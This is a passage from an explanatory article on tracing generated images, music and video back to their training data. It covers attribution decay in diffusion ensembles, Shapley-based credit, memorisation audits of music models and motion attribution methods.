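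| DAS (2024) | 0.786 / 0.762 | 0.762 / 0.804 | 0.715 / 0.733 |
| MUCS (2026) | 0.897 / 0.870 | 0.843 / 0.850 | 0.757 / 0.738 |
| TID (2026) | not tested / 0.835 | not tested / 0.889 | not tested / 0.783 |
| TIDE (2026) | not tested / 0.858 | not tested / 0.850 | not tested / 0.748 |

Forward-INF unlearns the output without protecting the model's other knowledge. The models in the May study had 100 to 146 million parameters, and neither study used more than 118,287 training images or a resolution above 64 × 64 pixels. Wang and colleagues considered even Stable Diffusion 1.4 too expensive to retrain for this kind of test.

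The two studies agree well, but they are not independent, since Joan Serrà is an author of both and each introduces its own method. Small differences in the table may be due to chance. In the September study, the averages had standard errors of up to 0.035. MUCS led both TID on CIFAR-10 and plain CLIP similarity on MS-COCO by about one standard error of the difference. TID's lead over CLIP similarity on MS-COCO was more than twice its standard error.

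TID's lead also depends on the measure. When Liu and colleagues judged the MS-COCO pictures by CLIP similarity alone, rankings based on DINO scored 0.811 and rankings based on CLIP scored 0.799, both above TID's 0.788. TID was ahead on the three other measures.

Methods with good results can still rank different works highest. In the May study, the top 2% lists of almost any two methods shared at most 35% of their entries. A creator near the top of one method's list may therefore be missing from another's, even if both lists pass the removal test. Serrà and colleagues combined the rankings of seven methods, which raised the MS-COCO result from 0.757 for MUCS alone to 0.801 but lowered the CIFAR-10 result from 0.897 to 0.834.

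## When no single training work made the difference

The removal tests for attribution methods leave out hundreds or thousands of works at once, so they can't show whether any one of those works was needed for a picture. Dai and Gifford instead removed each unit of training data in turn, generated the picture again and measured how much it had changed. They found that even the most important unit made less difference when the training set was larger, an effect called attribution decay.

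### Removing a unit without retraining

In *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, Dai and Gifford introduced a way to attribute pictures to their sources without retraining a model for every unit. Their generator, which they call a diffusion ensemble, consists of separate diffusion models, or components, that train on different but overlapping parts of the training set. At each denoising step, every component predicts the noise in the picture, and the program averages the predictions. To find out what the ensemble would have produced without a certain unit, the researchers switch off every component that trained on it and generate the picture again from the same noise, a process they call ablation.

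The training set has to be divided so that switching off these components doesn't completely remove any other unit. Each unit gets a codeword, a string of 0s and 1s with one digit for each component. A component trains on the unit only if its digit is 1. Every codeword is different, but all of them contain the same number of 1s. Four components with two 1s per codeword can serve six units:

| Unit | Codeword | Components trained on it | Still active after removing A |
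|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1100 | 1 and 2 | None |
| B | 1010 | 1 and 3 | 3 |
| C | 1001 | 1 and 4 | 4 |
| D | 0110 | 2 and 3 | 3 |
| E | 0101 | 2 and 4 | 4 |
| F | 0011 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |

The rule works for any number of components. Another unit would disappear along with A only if all its components were among A's. Since both units have the same number of components, they would then have the same components and therefore the same codeword, which the rule forbids.

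With 20 components and ten 1s per codeword, the number of possible codewords is

20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

so 20 training runs can take the place of 184,756. Two more components raise the limit to 705,432. Most of the ensembles in an earlier preprint, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), had 22 components, each trained on about half the data. The program still has to generate one picture for every removed unit, which took up to a few days for the largest sets.

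In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Gifford calls this the first exact method for efficient deletion on a large scale. The deletion is exact because the remaining components never trained on the unit. But Murata, Takida and colleagues point out in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026) that ablation leaves fewer components than an ensemble retrained without the unit would have. With ten 1s in 20 digits, every removal switches off half the ensemble and weakens some of the other units. A unit that shares nine of its ten components with the removed one is left with only one.

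### The counterfactual radius

Dai and Gifford summarise all the removals for one picture in a single number, the counterfactual radius. If y is the original picture, yⱼ is the picture generated without unit j, and d measures the difference between two pictures, then

radius of y = the largest of d(y, y₁), d(y, y₂), …, d(y, y_N)

A small radius means that the ensemble would have produced nearly the same picture with any one of the N units removed. The two main measures of difference were the distance between pixels, after scaling all images to the same size, and the semantic distance between embeddings from OpenCLIP, a network that relates images to text.

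They trained 24 ensembles on sets of 256 to 162,770 images from seven public collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs), CelebA (celebrity faces), and MetFaces and ArtBench (artworks). For each ensemble, they averaged the radii of 25 to 100 generated pictures. The average followed an inverse power law:

average radius ≈ a × (number of training images)^(−b)

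Here a and b are positive constants fitted to the results, so each tenfold increase in training images shrinks the radius by the same factor. The fit had an R² of 0.85 for pixel distance and 0.59 for semantic distance. Chance alone would tend to make the radius grow with the training set, because the radius is a maximum and larger sets usually have more units that could produce an unusually large difference.

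The pixel results are the more convincing of the two. In the 2024 preprint, Dai and Gifford also tried two measures based on DINOv2, another image network, and neither showed a statistically significant trend. The published study, however, reports significant decay with DINOv2.

The unit was a single image in sixteen of the ensembles, all images of one person in six, and all images by one artist in the remaining two. In all three groups, the radii were significantly smaller for the largest training set than for the smallest. The evidence is weakest for artists because it compares only two collections, which differ in content as well as size. According to the preprint, MetFaces has 1,336 images by 744 artists, and the ArtBench set has 50,000 images by 2,108 artists. ArtBench therefore averages about 24 images per artist and MetFaces fewer than two, yet removing an artist from ArtBench had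 less effect.

### Testing other explanations

A large training set differs from a small one in several ways, so Dai and Gifford repeated the experiment under other conditions. In every condition, the radius fell as the training set grew, by both pixel and semantic distance.

| Condition | Collection | Training images | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models, retrained without each image | MNIST | 256 and 1,024 | The ensemble design produces the decay |
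| Always 96 units | MNIST | 256 to 8,192 | Each removal takes a smaller share of a larger set |
| Equal number of passes through the data | CelebA | 10,627 and 162,770 | Models train on each image more often when the set is small |
| Text prompts | CelebA | 712 to 162,770 | Decay occurs only without prompts |
| Class labels | MNIST | 256 to 8,192 | Decay occurs only without labels |

The condition with 96 units controls for the fact that removing one image from 50,000 is a smaller loss than removing one from 500. Each removal took out about 1% of the data, or roughly three images from the smallest set and 85 from the largest.

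The retraining check required 1,282 models, two trained on complete sets and 1,280 each trained with one image missing. It shows that the radius also shrinks for ordinary models, at least as the training set grows from 256 to 1,024 handwritten digits, but not that ablation and retraining would pick the same influential image for a given picture. Paul Melcher, who has long worked in image licensing, therefore goes too far when he writes in Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources* that the check confirmed that ablation gives the same answer as retraining.

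For a closer comparison in the preprint, Dai and Gifford used 384 training images. For each of 1,024 generated digits, they listed the eight images whose removal changed the digit most and the eight that looked most like it. The two lists shared at least one image for 272 digits with removal by ablation and 283 with removal by retraining, compared with about 159 expected by chance. Although these rates are similar, ablation and retraining may have picked different images.

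They also tried a faster approximation, which uses the output's sensitivity to each component to predict the effect of removing it. Its list overlapped with the lookalikes in 838 cases. The approximation may favour lookalikes, or chance differences may hide some of the lookalikes' influence in the direct measurements. Its more plausible-looking lists are therefore not evidence that it is more accurate than retraining.

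A radius of exactly zero is practically impossible when pixel values can vary continuously, so the researchers trained one ensemble on digits made only of black and white pixels. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 had a radius of zero, meaning that no pixel changed whichever unit was removed. The ensemble's design made this easier to achieve. The training data was divided into 190 units of about 316 digits each, and each of the 20 components trained on only a tenth of the data. Removing a unit therefore switched off two of the 20 components, whereas the other ensembles lost about half of theirs.

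### When the closest match is wrong

If removing single works has little effect, the training image that looks most like an output is unlikely to be its cause. Dai and Gifford measured how often the closest match fails to identify the cause. They removed the unit of training data containing the closest image, generated the picture again and searched the original training set for its closest match. If the new picture still matched the removed unit, that unit could not have caused the match.

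Chance changes can also alter a match, so they repeated the procedure after removing a random unit instead. The false attribution rate is

share of matches unchanged after removing the matched unit / share unchanged after removing a random unit

Suppose 45 of 100 pictures keep their match after the ensemble loses the matched unit, and 90 keep it after losing a random one. The false attribution rate is then 45/90, or 50%.

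The rate was higher for ensembles with more training data. To rule out differences between collections as the cause, the researchers trained 62 ensembles on subsets of MNIST and 62 on subsets of Fashion-MNIST, then tested 1,024 pictures from each ensemble. For both collections, the rate rose almost steadily with the size of the training set, but it rose faster for one than for the other. An error rate measured on one collection therefore can't be applied to another.

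These figures apply only to matching by resemblance. Gradient and unlearning methods did better than similarity search in most of the removal tests. That doesn't contradict attribution decay, because removing the top 2% of a set of 50,000 takes out 1,000 images, which can change a picture even if removing any one of them would not. Dai and Gifford accept that attribution to larger groups of works remains possible, but they expect that refining the existing methods will not make typical outputs attributable to individual images, people or artists.

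### Why one work stops mattering

Dai and Gifford conjecture that the features a model depends on are repeated across its training set, so when one work is missing, the model can learn the same features from others. A feature depends on a single unit of the training set only when data is scarce.

The earlier example of an ideal denoiser with two one-number images, −1 and +1, shows how this could happen. Removing the image at +1 changed the estimate from 0.20 to −1. With ten images at each value, removing one at +1 lowers the estimate only to 0.15, and with 1,000 at each value, removing one changes it by 0.0005. Removing the same share of both groups has no effect. This may explain the results with 96 units. A random 85 digits out of 8,192 probably all resemble others that remain, while a random three out of 256 may include the only example of a 4 drawn in a certain way.

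A photograph can be largely redundant as training data even if no other image resembles it as a whole, because almost every patch of its sky, grass and brickwork can have a close equivalent in other training images. A network that assembles pictures from patches, as Kamb and Ganguli's convolutional networks do, can therefore learn most of the same content without that photograph.

*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues, 2023) suggests that even an entire training set can be replaceable. The researchers trained two networks on sets of face photographs with no images in common. With small sets, each network reproduced its own training images, but with large enough sets, both networks turned the same noise into nearly the same new face. The researchers attribute this partly to the networks' design, which tends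 to build images from wave-like patterns that follow the contours. A face generated this way depends on what the photographs have in common and on how the network processes images, so it makes little sense to look for one photograph behind it.

Developers remove duplicates from training data to reduce copying. If Dai and Gifford's redundancy conjecture is right, this could also make outputs easier to attribute, because fewer works would have substitutes. Decay should also occur in other kinds of model, since redundancy is a property of the data. According to MIT, whether decay occurs in large language models is still an open question.

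### When several works would each have been enough

A small radius shows that no single unit was necessary, but the picture may still derive from the training works. Suppose a training set contains 100 copies of a photograph, and the model reproduces it. If each file is a unit, removing one leaves 99, and the model will probably still reproduce the photograph. The radius is then small even though the output is a copy. This is realistic, since most of the images that Carlini and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 duplicates.

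Melcher objects in Kaptur that ablation removes a file, but the work survives in the reproductions, crops and descriptions that any large collection contains. Dai similarly says in Yavuz (2026), *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, that a generator trained without any of David Hockney's paintings might still produce something like *A Bigger Splash* if its training data contained parodies or other traces of the painting. Dai also says that if every artwork were missing, there would be no model. The preprint lists as a limitation the lack of tests that remove several sources together.

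The false attribution rate has the same weakness. If a picture still matches a removed photograph because the model learned from a duplicate, the calculation counts the match as false.

An investigator can reduce the problem by treating all copies of a work as one unit. A search for near-copies will find most reproductions, but it will miss written descriptions and many parodies. Unlearning a whole group, as Murata and colleagues do with GUDA, helps only if all the substitutes belong to that group.

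In *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*, Murata and colleagues tested substitutes directly. They started with SDXL, an openly released image generator, and left its parameters unchanged. Their nine sources were four virtual artists and five invented characters. They trained a separate LoRA (a small set of added parameters) on each source's images alone. A fixed rule compares the prompt with each available source's material and sets how strongly to apply that source's LoRA. Because no part of the rule is trained on all the sources together, deleting a source's LoRA and other stored data gives exactly the model they would have built without that source. In every case they tested, the result was identical bit for bit.

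They then added near-duplicates of two characters. Each character disappeared from the generated pictures only when both versions were removed. Removing one version raised the loss on the generated picture less than half as much as removing both. A test that removes one source at a time would therefore underestimate the influence of both versions.

By contrast, characters without a duplicate never appeared when a prompt named them after the researchers had removed their source. Content from only one source can evidently stay attributable even when the underlying generator has learned from a huge collection. However, the design makes attribution easier than usual because it keeps each source's influence in its own LoRA. It can't trace anything SDXL learned before the LoRAs were added, and it can't be applied to a model already trained on all sources together.

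### Dividing credit with Shapley values

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, gives credit to contributors who could have replaced one another. It starts with a number v(S) for every group S of contributors, such as 1 if a model trained on their works can make the picture and 0 if it can't. Contributors then join one at a time, and each receives the increase in v that their arrival causes. The Shapley value is a contributor's average increase over all possible orders of arrival. Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026), in *SurrogateSHAP*, give the equivalent formula for n contributors:

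value of i = (1/n) × sum over all groups S without i of [v(S with i) − v(S)] / (number of groups of the same size as S without i)

Suppose a picture shows a character created by C in a style that the model can learn from either A's work or B's. To produce the picture, the model must have been trained on C's work and on the work of at least one of A and B.

| Order of arrival | Who makes the picture possible |
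|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

C gets 4/6 of the credit, and A and B get 1/6 each. Scoring each contributor by removing it alone would give C a 1 and artists A and B a 0, although the picture could not exist without at least one of the two artists.

Shapley values cannot identify a single source when there isn't one. If any one of 1,000 artists could have supplied the style, C would get 99.9% of the credit and the artists would share the other 0.1%. Being easy to replace reduces the artists' combined credit as well as each artist's share.

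The calculation also takes a lot of computation. Twenty contributors can form 1,048,576 different groups, and in principle each group needs its own trained model. Lu and colleagues avoid this training by using the complete model for every group and generating pictures only from prompts linked to that group's contributors. They fit decision trees to the results and calculate the Shapley values from the trees. Their method values contributors by the quality or variety of many outputs, so it doesn't explain a single picture. It also assumes that the model would respond to the remaining prompts nearly the same way if it had never trained on the other contributors' works. That assumption fails if the model learned how to draw one artist's subjects from another artist's paintings.

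Murata and colleagues could calculate Shapley values exactly because their small models let them form every group by recombining LoRAs. They did this for 238 pictures, each showing a named character and a subject that two artists covered. They then changed only the rule that divides the weight between the two artists. When the rule divided the weight equally, both artists received the same credit on average. When it gave more weight to the artist who fitted the prompt better, that artist received more credit, although neither artist's works had changed. A Shapley value therefore depends on both the works and how the developer combines them.

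### From 160,000 images to a billion

The largest training set in the study had 162,770 images, while Dai and Gifford estimate that many commercial models train on up to about a billion. That is more than 6,000 times as many, whereas the training sets they tested spanned a 636-fold range. In the preprint, they extended the fitted line to 100 million images and predicted a pixel radius too small to notice. The prediction is plausible, but the line combines image collections for which the radius shrinks at different rates, and commercial generators also differ in size, training and prompts.

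An average radius gives little information about rare exceptions. Dai and Gifford note that a model trained on vast amounts of data can still produce an attributable picture, and that large commercial models make near-copies of training images roughly once in a million outputs. Their samples were too small to detect such cases. The tests with text prompts used only faces, so they don't show what happens when a prompt names a painter or a fictional character. Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* overstates the evidence in reporting that an output can look exactly like an artist's work and would still be the same had the model not been trained on that work.

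The ensemble design may also hide some influence. When an ordinary model has memorised an image, its predictions pull the noisy picture towards that image. In an ensemble, about half the components never trained on the image, so averaging could weaken the pull and make copies rarer. The ensembles trained on small sets produced blurrier pictures than single models, which would fit this explanation. Razafindralambo found in *When Are Two Scores Better than One?* that averaging diffusion models generally lowers the loss without consistently improving the pictures, but that result does not show how much influence a single work loses.

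Switching off half the components can change a picture even if the removed unit had no influence, which makes the radius larger. If components become more alike as their training sets grow, as the two networks trained on separate sets of faces did, this added part of the radius shrinks too. The power law could then partly reflect growing agreement between the components. Researchers could measure this effect by switching off random halves of the ensemble that don't correspond to any unit. A small radius would still be good evidence about the individual picture, since components that never trained on the unit produced nearly the same result.

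The published responses are mostly commentary. The most useful replication would use larger models and remove groups of similar works together. Ablation cannot be used to test existing commercial generators, because they were not built from components that can be switched off. A company using attribution decay to defend a particular picture would have to extrapolate from other models, build its own ensemble, or retrain its generator without the disputed works.

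## Tracing music and video

A generated song or video may take only a few seconds from a source, so an investigator has to decide how long a stretch to score and how to combine the scores of many stretches. The investigator also has to choose which aspect to look for, such as a tune, a drum sound or the way something moves. There is less evidence than for images, mainly because retraining a music or video generator to check a ranking takes so much computation.

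### Scoring segments and whole works

A music trace can score whole tracks or segments of them. Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026), in *ARIA*, studied a generator whose three parts process 10, 4 and 2 seconds of sound at a time, and they cut the training tracks into segments of the same lengths. Their 67,219 tracks became 200,798 ten-second segments and about a million two-second segments. Since creators want credit for tracks, the segment scores must then be combined into one score per track.

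The choice between an average and a maximum can reverse a ranking. Suppose one segment of a 30-segment track scores 0.9 and the others score 0.1. The track's average is about 0.13, so it ranks below a track whose segments all score 0.2, but it ranks far above that track if the maximum is used. Averaging favours tracks that are relevant throughout. Using the maximum can reveal a single borrowed passage, but it also gives long tracks more chances of a high score by accident.

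Han and colleagues average the scores after putting each output's scores on a common scale. Where a few extreme values would dominate, they replace the scores with ranks. Ranks make the average more stable but hide how far a copied passage stood out from the rest.

A measure that compares whole videos can miss a single copied frame. An earlier measure of copying joined the embeddings of all of a video's frames into one list and compared the lists of two videos. If two 16-frame videos share one identical frame in the same position and are otherwise unrelated, their lists have a similarity of only 1/16, or about 0.06. *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (Chen, Liu et al., 2024) instead compares every frame of one video with every frame of the other and keeps the highest score, which in this example is 1. On 1,000 generated videos that people had labelled as copied or not,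 the new measure had an AUC of 99.5%, compared with 97.4% for the earlier one. But it makes 256 comparisons for each pair of 16-frame videos, so a threshold set on single images may produce too many false matches.

A single score also doesn't show which aspect of a work matched. Two training tracks might both score 0.7 for the same output, one for using the same chords on different instruments and the other for having the same guitar sound in a different tune. A songwriter would care about the first match and a guitarist about the second. Han and colleagues note that courts and musicologists examine melody, harmony and rhythm separately. Recordings also have timbre, the quality that makes a guitar and a piano sound different on the same note.

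### Copying by music models

Modrzejewski and colleagues report that few developers of music models measure how much their systems copy. The developers of *YuE* (2025), an open model that generates whole songs, are an exception. They gave the model the original lyrics and a 30-second excerpt for each of 1,200 training songs, then used a network that recognises melodies to compare its output with the training songs. The highest 1% of similarity scores were clearly lower than those between known cover versions, and they concluded that the model recombines patterns rather than memorising entire songs.

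This check could easily miss occasional copies. Comparing all 1,200 outputs with all 1,200 training songs gives 1.44 million pairs, so the highest 1% contains 14,400. Even 100 copied songs would make up less than 1% of that group. *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026) reports that other researchers later got YuE to replicate songs by prompting it with the songs' exact lyrics, and that filters in closed systems have not reliably prevented such copying. It describes the evidence that models imitate individual artists' styles as anecdotal, and says that researchers do not yet know the mechanisms behind either kind of imitation.

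On 31 July 2026, the Regional Court in Munich held that two versions of Suno, a commercial song generator, had memorised and reproduced six musical works, according to *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The judgment is not final.

Kim and colleagues also audited their own generator, MixAudio, which makes stems, the separate instrumental parts of a track, from recordings the user supplies. They used four methods to search the training set for matches to 994 generated stems. At least one method flagged 171 stems, and three of the researchers listened to these and confirmed 32 as copies. In 31 cases, the training set contained a second copy of the recording supplied as a prompt, so the model may have been following its prompt. The remaining stem reproduced a recording the user had not supplied. It reappeared with all eight seeds the team tried, but never after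 they removed the accompanying music from the input.

The company's own network, musicDNA, found 29 of the 32 copies, and CLEWS, a public network that recognises different versions of a piece, found 22. CLAP, which matches sounds with written descriptions, found one, and a test for exact token matches found none. These figures somewhat favour musicDNA because the listeners were its developers and copies that all four searches missed were not counted. About half or more of the stems that musicDNA and CLEWS flagged were not copies, so a person still had to listen to them. The audit left out vocals, bass and drums.

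Modrzejewski and colleagues describe similar results for audio diffusion models. Comparing spectrograms, which chart the strength of each frequency over time, detected copying more reliably than comparing embeddings, and copying increased as the training set shrank. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) describes a way to reduce copying during generation by steering each denoising step away from memorised content. A copying rate therefore applies to a model with particular settings, and the same model may copy more without this protection.

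### What audio embeddings pick up

When an output is not a near-copy, tracing it requires matching something less exact, such as a player's style. Yu and Liu tested this by fine-tuning models on known clips, as Wang and colleagues had done with images. They made 648 versions of three text-to-music models, AudioLDM2, Mustango and Stable Audio Open, each fine-tuned on one, three or six clips representing one of 50 melodies, 25 instruments, 50 musicians or 8 genres. They then generated 95,456 samples with prompts that put the melody, instrument, musician or genre in a new setting, such as a string quartet arrangement of the melody.

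For each sample, a search had to find the source clips among 228,000 other ten-second clips. The table gives the share of source clips that appeared in the top ten results, averaged over four embedding networks and three generators.

| Target | Source clips per model | Found in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | 3 | 46.5% |
| Musician | 3 | 30.5% |
| Melody | 1 | 23.9% |
| Genre | 3 | 10.1% |

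A random search would place a given clip in the top ten less than once in 20,000 tries, so the embeddings contain information about the sources. The exact percentages are less certain because Yu and Liu reserved about 15% of the targets for testing, which is around four instruments and only one or two genres.

The results depended as much on the generator as on the target. Searches found 48.7% of the sources for Stable Audio Open, 20.5% for Mustango and 14.0% for AudioLDM2. Yu and Liu suggest that Stable Audio Open stays closer to the clips it was fine-tuned on. The best embedding network, a version of MERT trained on large amounts of music, scored 39.7%. The worst, a codec designed to compress and restore sound, scored 12.9%. Training an extra layer on the planted examples raised the results for the two MERT versions by about four percentage points but hardly helped the other networks.

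Some failures may come from the generator rather than the search, since no search can recognise a melody that the sample doesn't contain. A search layer trained on samples that placed a melody in a new genre found the melody in 36.5% of cases, compared with 17.8% for one trained on samples with new scenes and accompaniments. Yu and Liu think prompts for a new scene often don't keep the output close enough to the melody.

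The share of source clips found for musicians fell from 35.2% to 21.4% when there were six source clips instead of three. Part of this drop comes from the measure, because finding two source clips scores 67% when there are three and 33% when there are six. Yu and Liu did not test gradient or unlearning methods because the developers of the existing music versions had not released their code, so it remains unknown whether those methods would do better.

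Han and colleagues examined what the embedding networks respond to. For each network, they took the ordering of training tracks that contributed most to its rankings across all outputs, then measured how well simple features of timbre, harmony and rhythm predicted that ordering. On a scale where 1 is perfect, timbre predicted MERT's ordering at 0.90, harmony at 0.68 and rhythm at 0.32. For CLAP, the figures were 0.49, 0.36 and 0.24. They were lowest for CLEWS, at 0.45, 0.23 and 0.14, which makes sense because CLEWS must recognise a song even when its instruments and style change. These lower figures also help explain why CLEWS found 22 copies in the MixAudio audit and CLAP found only one.

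Embedding search does not use the generator, so its results depend on what the embedding network responds to, not on what the generator learned. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study by Julia Barnett and others in which similarity rankings largely agreed with listeners' judgments. This is good evidence that the search finds music people consider similar.

### Unlearning a generated track

*Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (Choi, Koo and colleagues, 2025) applies AbU, the unlearning method developed for images, to a text-to-music diffusion model trained on 115,000 tracks, about 4,356 hours of music. The researchers took one unlearning step for each output.

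They chose the settings by making the model unlearn 40 of its training tracks, one at a time. If the method works, the loss should rise most on the unlearned track, giving it rank 1. Short tracks caused trouble because the model processes about two minutes of sound at once. The program pads shorter tracks with silence, so unlearning the track also meant unlearning the silence.

| Weights changed | When the program ignored the added silence | Average rank of the unlearned track |
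|---|---|---|
| All transformer layers | Never | 6,615.7 |
| All transformer layers | During unlearning and measurement | 1.0 |
| All transformer layers | During unlearning only | 1.0 |
| Self-attention layers | During unlearning only | 1.1 |
| Cross-attention layers | During unlearning only | 1.4 |
| Key and value weights in cross-attention | During unlearning only | 103.2 |

When Choi and colleagues ignored the silence in both steps, some very short tracks ranked high for different targets, so they ignored it only during unlearning. They also changed all the transformer layers, the main layers of the network. Changing only the key and value weights, as Wang and colleagues had done for images, gave much worse results, so a developer can't simply copy the settings from an image model.

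Finding the unlearned track is a necessary test but an easy one, because the model has just unlearned the work that should rank first. A generated track normally has no exact copy in the training set, so for 16 generated tracks, Choi and colleagues could only compare their scores with those of other methods, which cannot confirm that the ranking was right. The correlation was 0.56 with a measure of similarity inside the generator, 0.46 with CLAP, 0.32 with CLEWS and 0.11 with a method that uses the model's last layer.

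The unlearning scores were concentrated on a few tracks for each output. The researchers did not retrain the model without those tracks, so we can't conclude that they supplied most of the music. Later work on images by Joan Serrà, who also worked on the music study, and colleagues gives reason for caution, because AbU did hardly better than chance. They criticise existing unlearning methods for their sensitive settings and simplistic scoring. Complete Music Update (2026), a trade publication, also found a large gap between a newspaper headline about the technique and what the music study demonstrated.

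The method also requires a lot of computation. For each output, the unlearning step takes about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, and measuring the losses takes about five hours on eight, for a total of about 40 processor hours. A busy service would therefore need a fast embedding like TIDE.

A single step barely affected the quality of the model's music. Making a model permanently forget a collection is much harder. In *No Encore*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to make the small version of MusicGen forget roughly 500 clips from Pond5, a music library that supplied part of its training data. One method raised the loss on those clips for 10,000 steps. The other, random labelling, trained the model for 1,000 steps to associate the clips' descriptions with unrelated music. The table gives the Fréchet audio distance, which measures how much generated music differs statistically from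 real music.

| Model | Prompts from the clips to forget | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.33 | 4.91 |
| After raising the loss | 3.87 | 9.46 |
| After random labelling | 3.88 | 9.93 |

Both methods worsened the score by about 16% on the music they were supposed to remove and roughly doubled it on everything else. The researchers concluded that existing unlearning methods do not work when applied directly to text-to-music models. Unlike AbU, neither method protected the model's other knowledge.

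The small change on the Pond5 prompts is harder to interpret than the damage elsewhere. MusicGen was trained on 20,000 hours of music, so a model trained without those 500 clips might have performed just as well on the same prompts by drawing on similar tracks. The study had no such model for comparison.

### When every output gets the same sources

A ranking is useless for tracing if it hardly depends on the output. *ARIA* includes checks for this that need only the scores, arranged in a table with one row per training segment and one column per output. Here is a table that fails:

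| Segment | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The scores differ, but all three outputs get the same ranking. Han and colleagues detect this with κ, the average correlation between pairs of columns, ignoring its sign. In this table κ is 1. They also calculate r₁, the share of the table's total squared values that one fixed list of segment scores can reproduce when scaled for each output. It is also 1 here. Another check, p, measures how much of each column comes from its average. A column of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 has a p above 0.999.

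A high p is not necessarily a problem, because adding the same amount to every score in a column leaves the ranking unchanged. A large constant can also push r₁ close to 1 even when the rankings in the table differ. Adding a constant doesn't change a correlation, so κ is the clearest warning of the three.

Han and colleagues compared these checks with the LDS for a model that writes piano music as notes. Other researchers had already published LDS results for that model. The table covered 5,000 training segments and 178 outputs.

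| Method | LDS | κ | r₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, combining ten models | 0.318 | 0.022 | 0.047 |
| TracIn (gradient products from several training stages) | 0.149 | 0.106 | 0.102 |
| Cosine between gradients | 0.112 | 0.123 | 0.137 |
| Plain gradient products | 0.089 | 0.129 | 0.147 |

They write that all four of their checks rank the methods in the same order as the LDS, but their figures support this only for κ and r₁. With four methods, a random order would match the LDS one time in 24. They also call the rankings from TracIn and plain gradient products largely independent of the output, although the correlations of 0.11 and 0.13 are far below those of a table that has collapsed.

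The checks are more revealing for the three-part sound generator, which Han and colleagues considered too expensive to retrain. One part predicts a musical outline, another the rough sound and a third the fine detail. The table gives κ for each part over 7,148 outputs. LoGra and FactGrass are newer gradient methods designed for large models.

| Method | Outline | Rough sound | Fine detail |
|---|---|---|---|
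| TRAK | 0.076 | 0.991 | 0.641 |
| Cosine between gradients | 0.374 | 0.997 | 0.736 |
| LoGra | 0.013 | 0.049 | 0.272 |
| FactGrass | 0.012 | 0.046 | 0.663 |

TRAK was the best method on piano music, but for the rough sound it gave almost the same scores to every output. A good LDS on one model therefore doesn't guarantee that a method will work on another model, or even on every part of the same generator. A low κ doesn't show that a ranking is right, since random scores would also have a κ near zero. *ARIA* can rule out rankings that always list the same tracks. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026) splits music scores into global, group and specific parts.

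Han and colleagues tested which musical aspects a ranking reflects by measuring how alike the 300 highest-ranked tracks for each output were in rhythm, harmony and timbre, compared with random groups of 300. With FactGrass and the outline part, the top-ranked tracks were on average 2.5 standard deviations more alike in timbre than random groups and 1.1 more alike in rhythm, but 0.8 less alike in harmony. The audio version leaves out melody because extracting it from a full recording is still unreliable.

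The ranking by gradient cosines for the rough sound hardly changed from one output to the next, which made it the least informative. It also had by far the most striking result, with tracks 29.6 standard deviations more alike in timbre than random groups, so without the check on κ it would have looked like the best evidence. After the researchers subtracted the common pattern from the scores, the tracks were 7.6 standard deviations less alike than random groups.

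The comparison also measures only how much the listed tracks resemble each other, not how much they resemble the output. The tracks might all share a guitar sound that the output doesn't contain, so in a dispute the result can't identify what the output took from them.

### Copied frames and copied movement

A video model can copy what a training video shows, how things move in it, or both. Chen and colleagues gave open-source video models 500 prompts that were especially likely to trigger copying, and recovered training videos from every model they tested. Some outputs reproduced still images, because developers often build a video generator on top of an image generator that has its own training set. A search for a video's source must therefore cover image collections too. Models later fine-tuned on private videos still reproduced public ones. Because the prompts were chosen to trigger copying,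 the results don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

To detect copied movement, Chen and colleagues use optical flow, which records how far and in what direction each point of the picture moves from one frame to the next. Their program uses cosine similarity to compare the direction of movement at each position in the generated and training videos, then averages the result over the picture. It then averages over three consecutive steps and keeps the highest score found anywhere in the two videos. Because cosine similarity ignores speed, a slow movement and a fast one along the same path can match. The method can miss a movement that the model has mirrored or shifted to another part of the picture.

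Many unrelated videos contain similar camera movements or hardly any movement. The program therefore discards stretches where almost everything moves in one direction, as in a camera pan, and stretches that are nearly still. This filter raised the AUC against human labels from 75.8% to 97.4%.

### Tracing movement to training clips

Similar movement can have many causes, and Wu, Paschalidou and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Attribution for Video Generation*, tried to estimate which training clips actually influence it. Their method, Motive, is a gradient method that gives more weight to the moving parts of a video. A tracking program measures how far each point moves between frames, and Motive converts the distances to weights between 0 and 1:

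weight = (movement − smallest movement) / (largest movement − smallest movement)

It then multiplies the model's squared error at each position by the weight and averages the results across all positions and frames. Suppose three positions move by 0, 5 and 10 pixels, giving them weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. If the squared error at each is 0.04, they contribute 0, 0.02 and 0.04 to the loss, so a still background contributes nothing. This doesn't fully separate motion from appearance, because the error on a rolling red ball depends on its colour and shape as well as its path.

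Motive takes the gradient of this weighted loss for a query video and for every training clip, and ranks the clips by the cosine between the gradients. Three shortcuts make this affordable for models with billions of parameters:

- It leaves out the curvature matrix.
- It uses a single timestep and the same noise for all videos. The resulting rankings had a correlation of 0.66 with those from ten timesteps.
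- It compresses each gradient to 512 numbers, which gave a correlation of 0.75 with rankings from full gradients. Using 2,048 numbers raised this only to 0.76.

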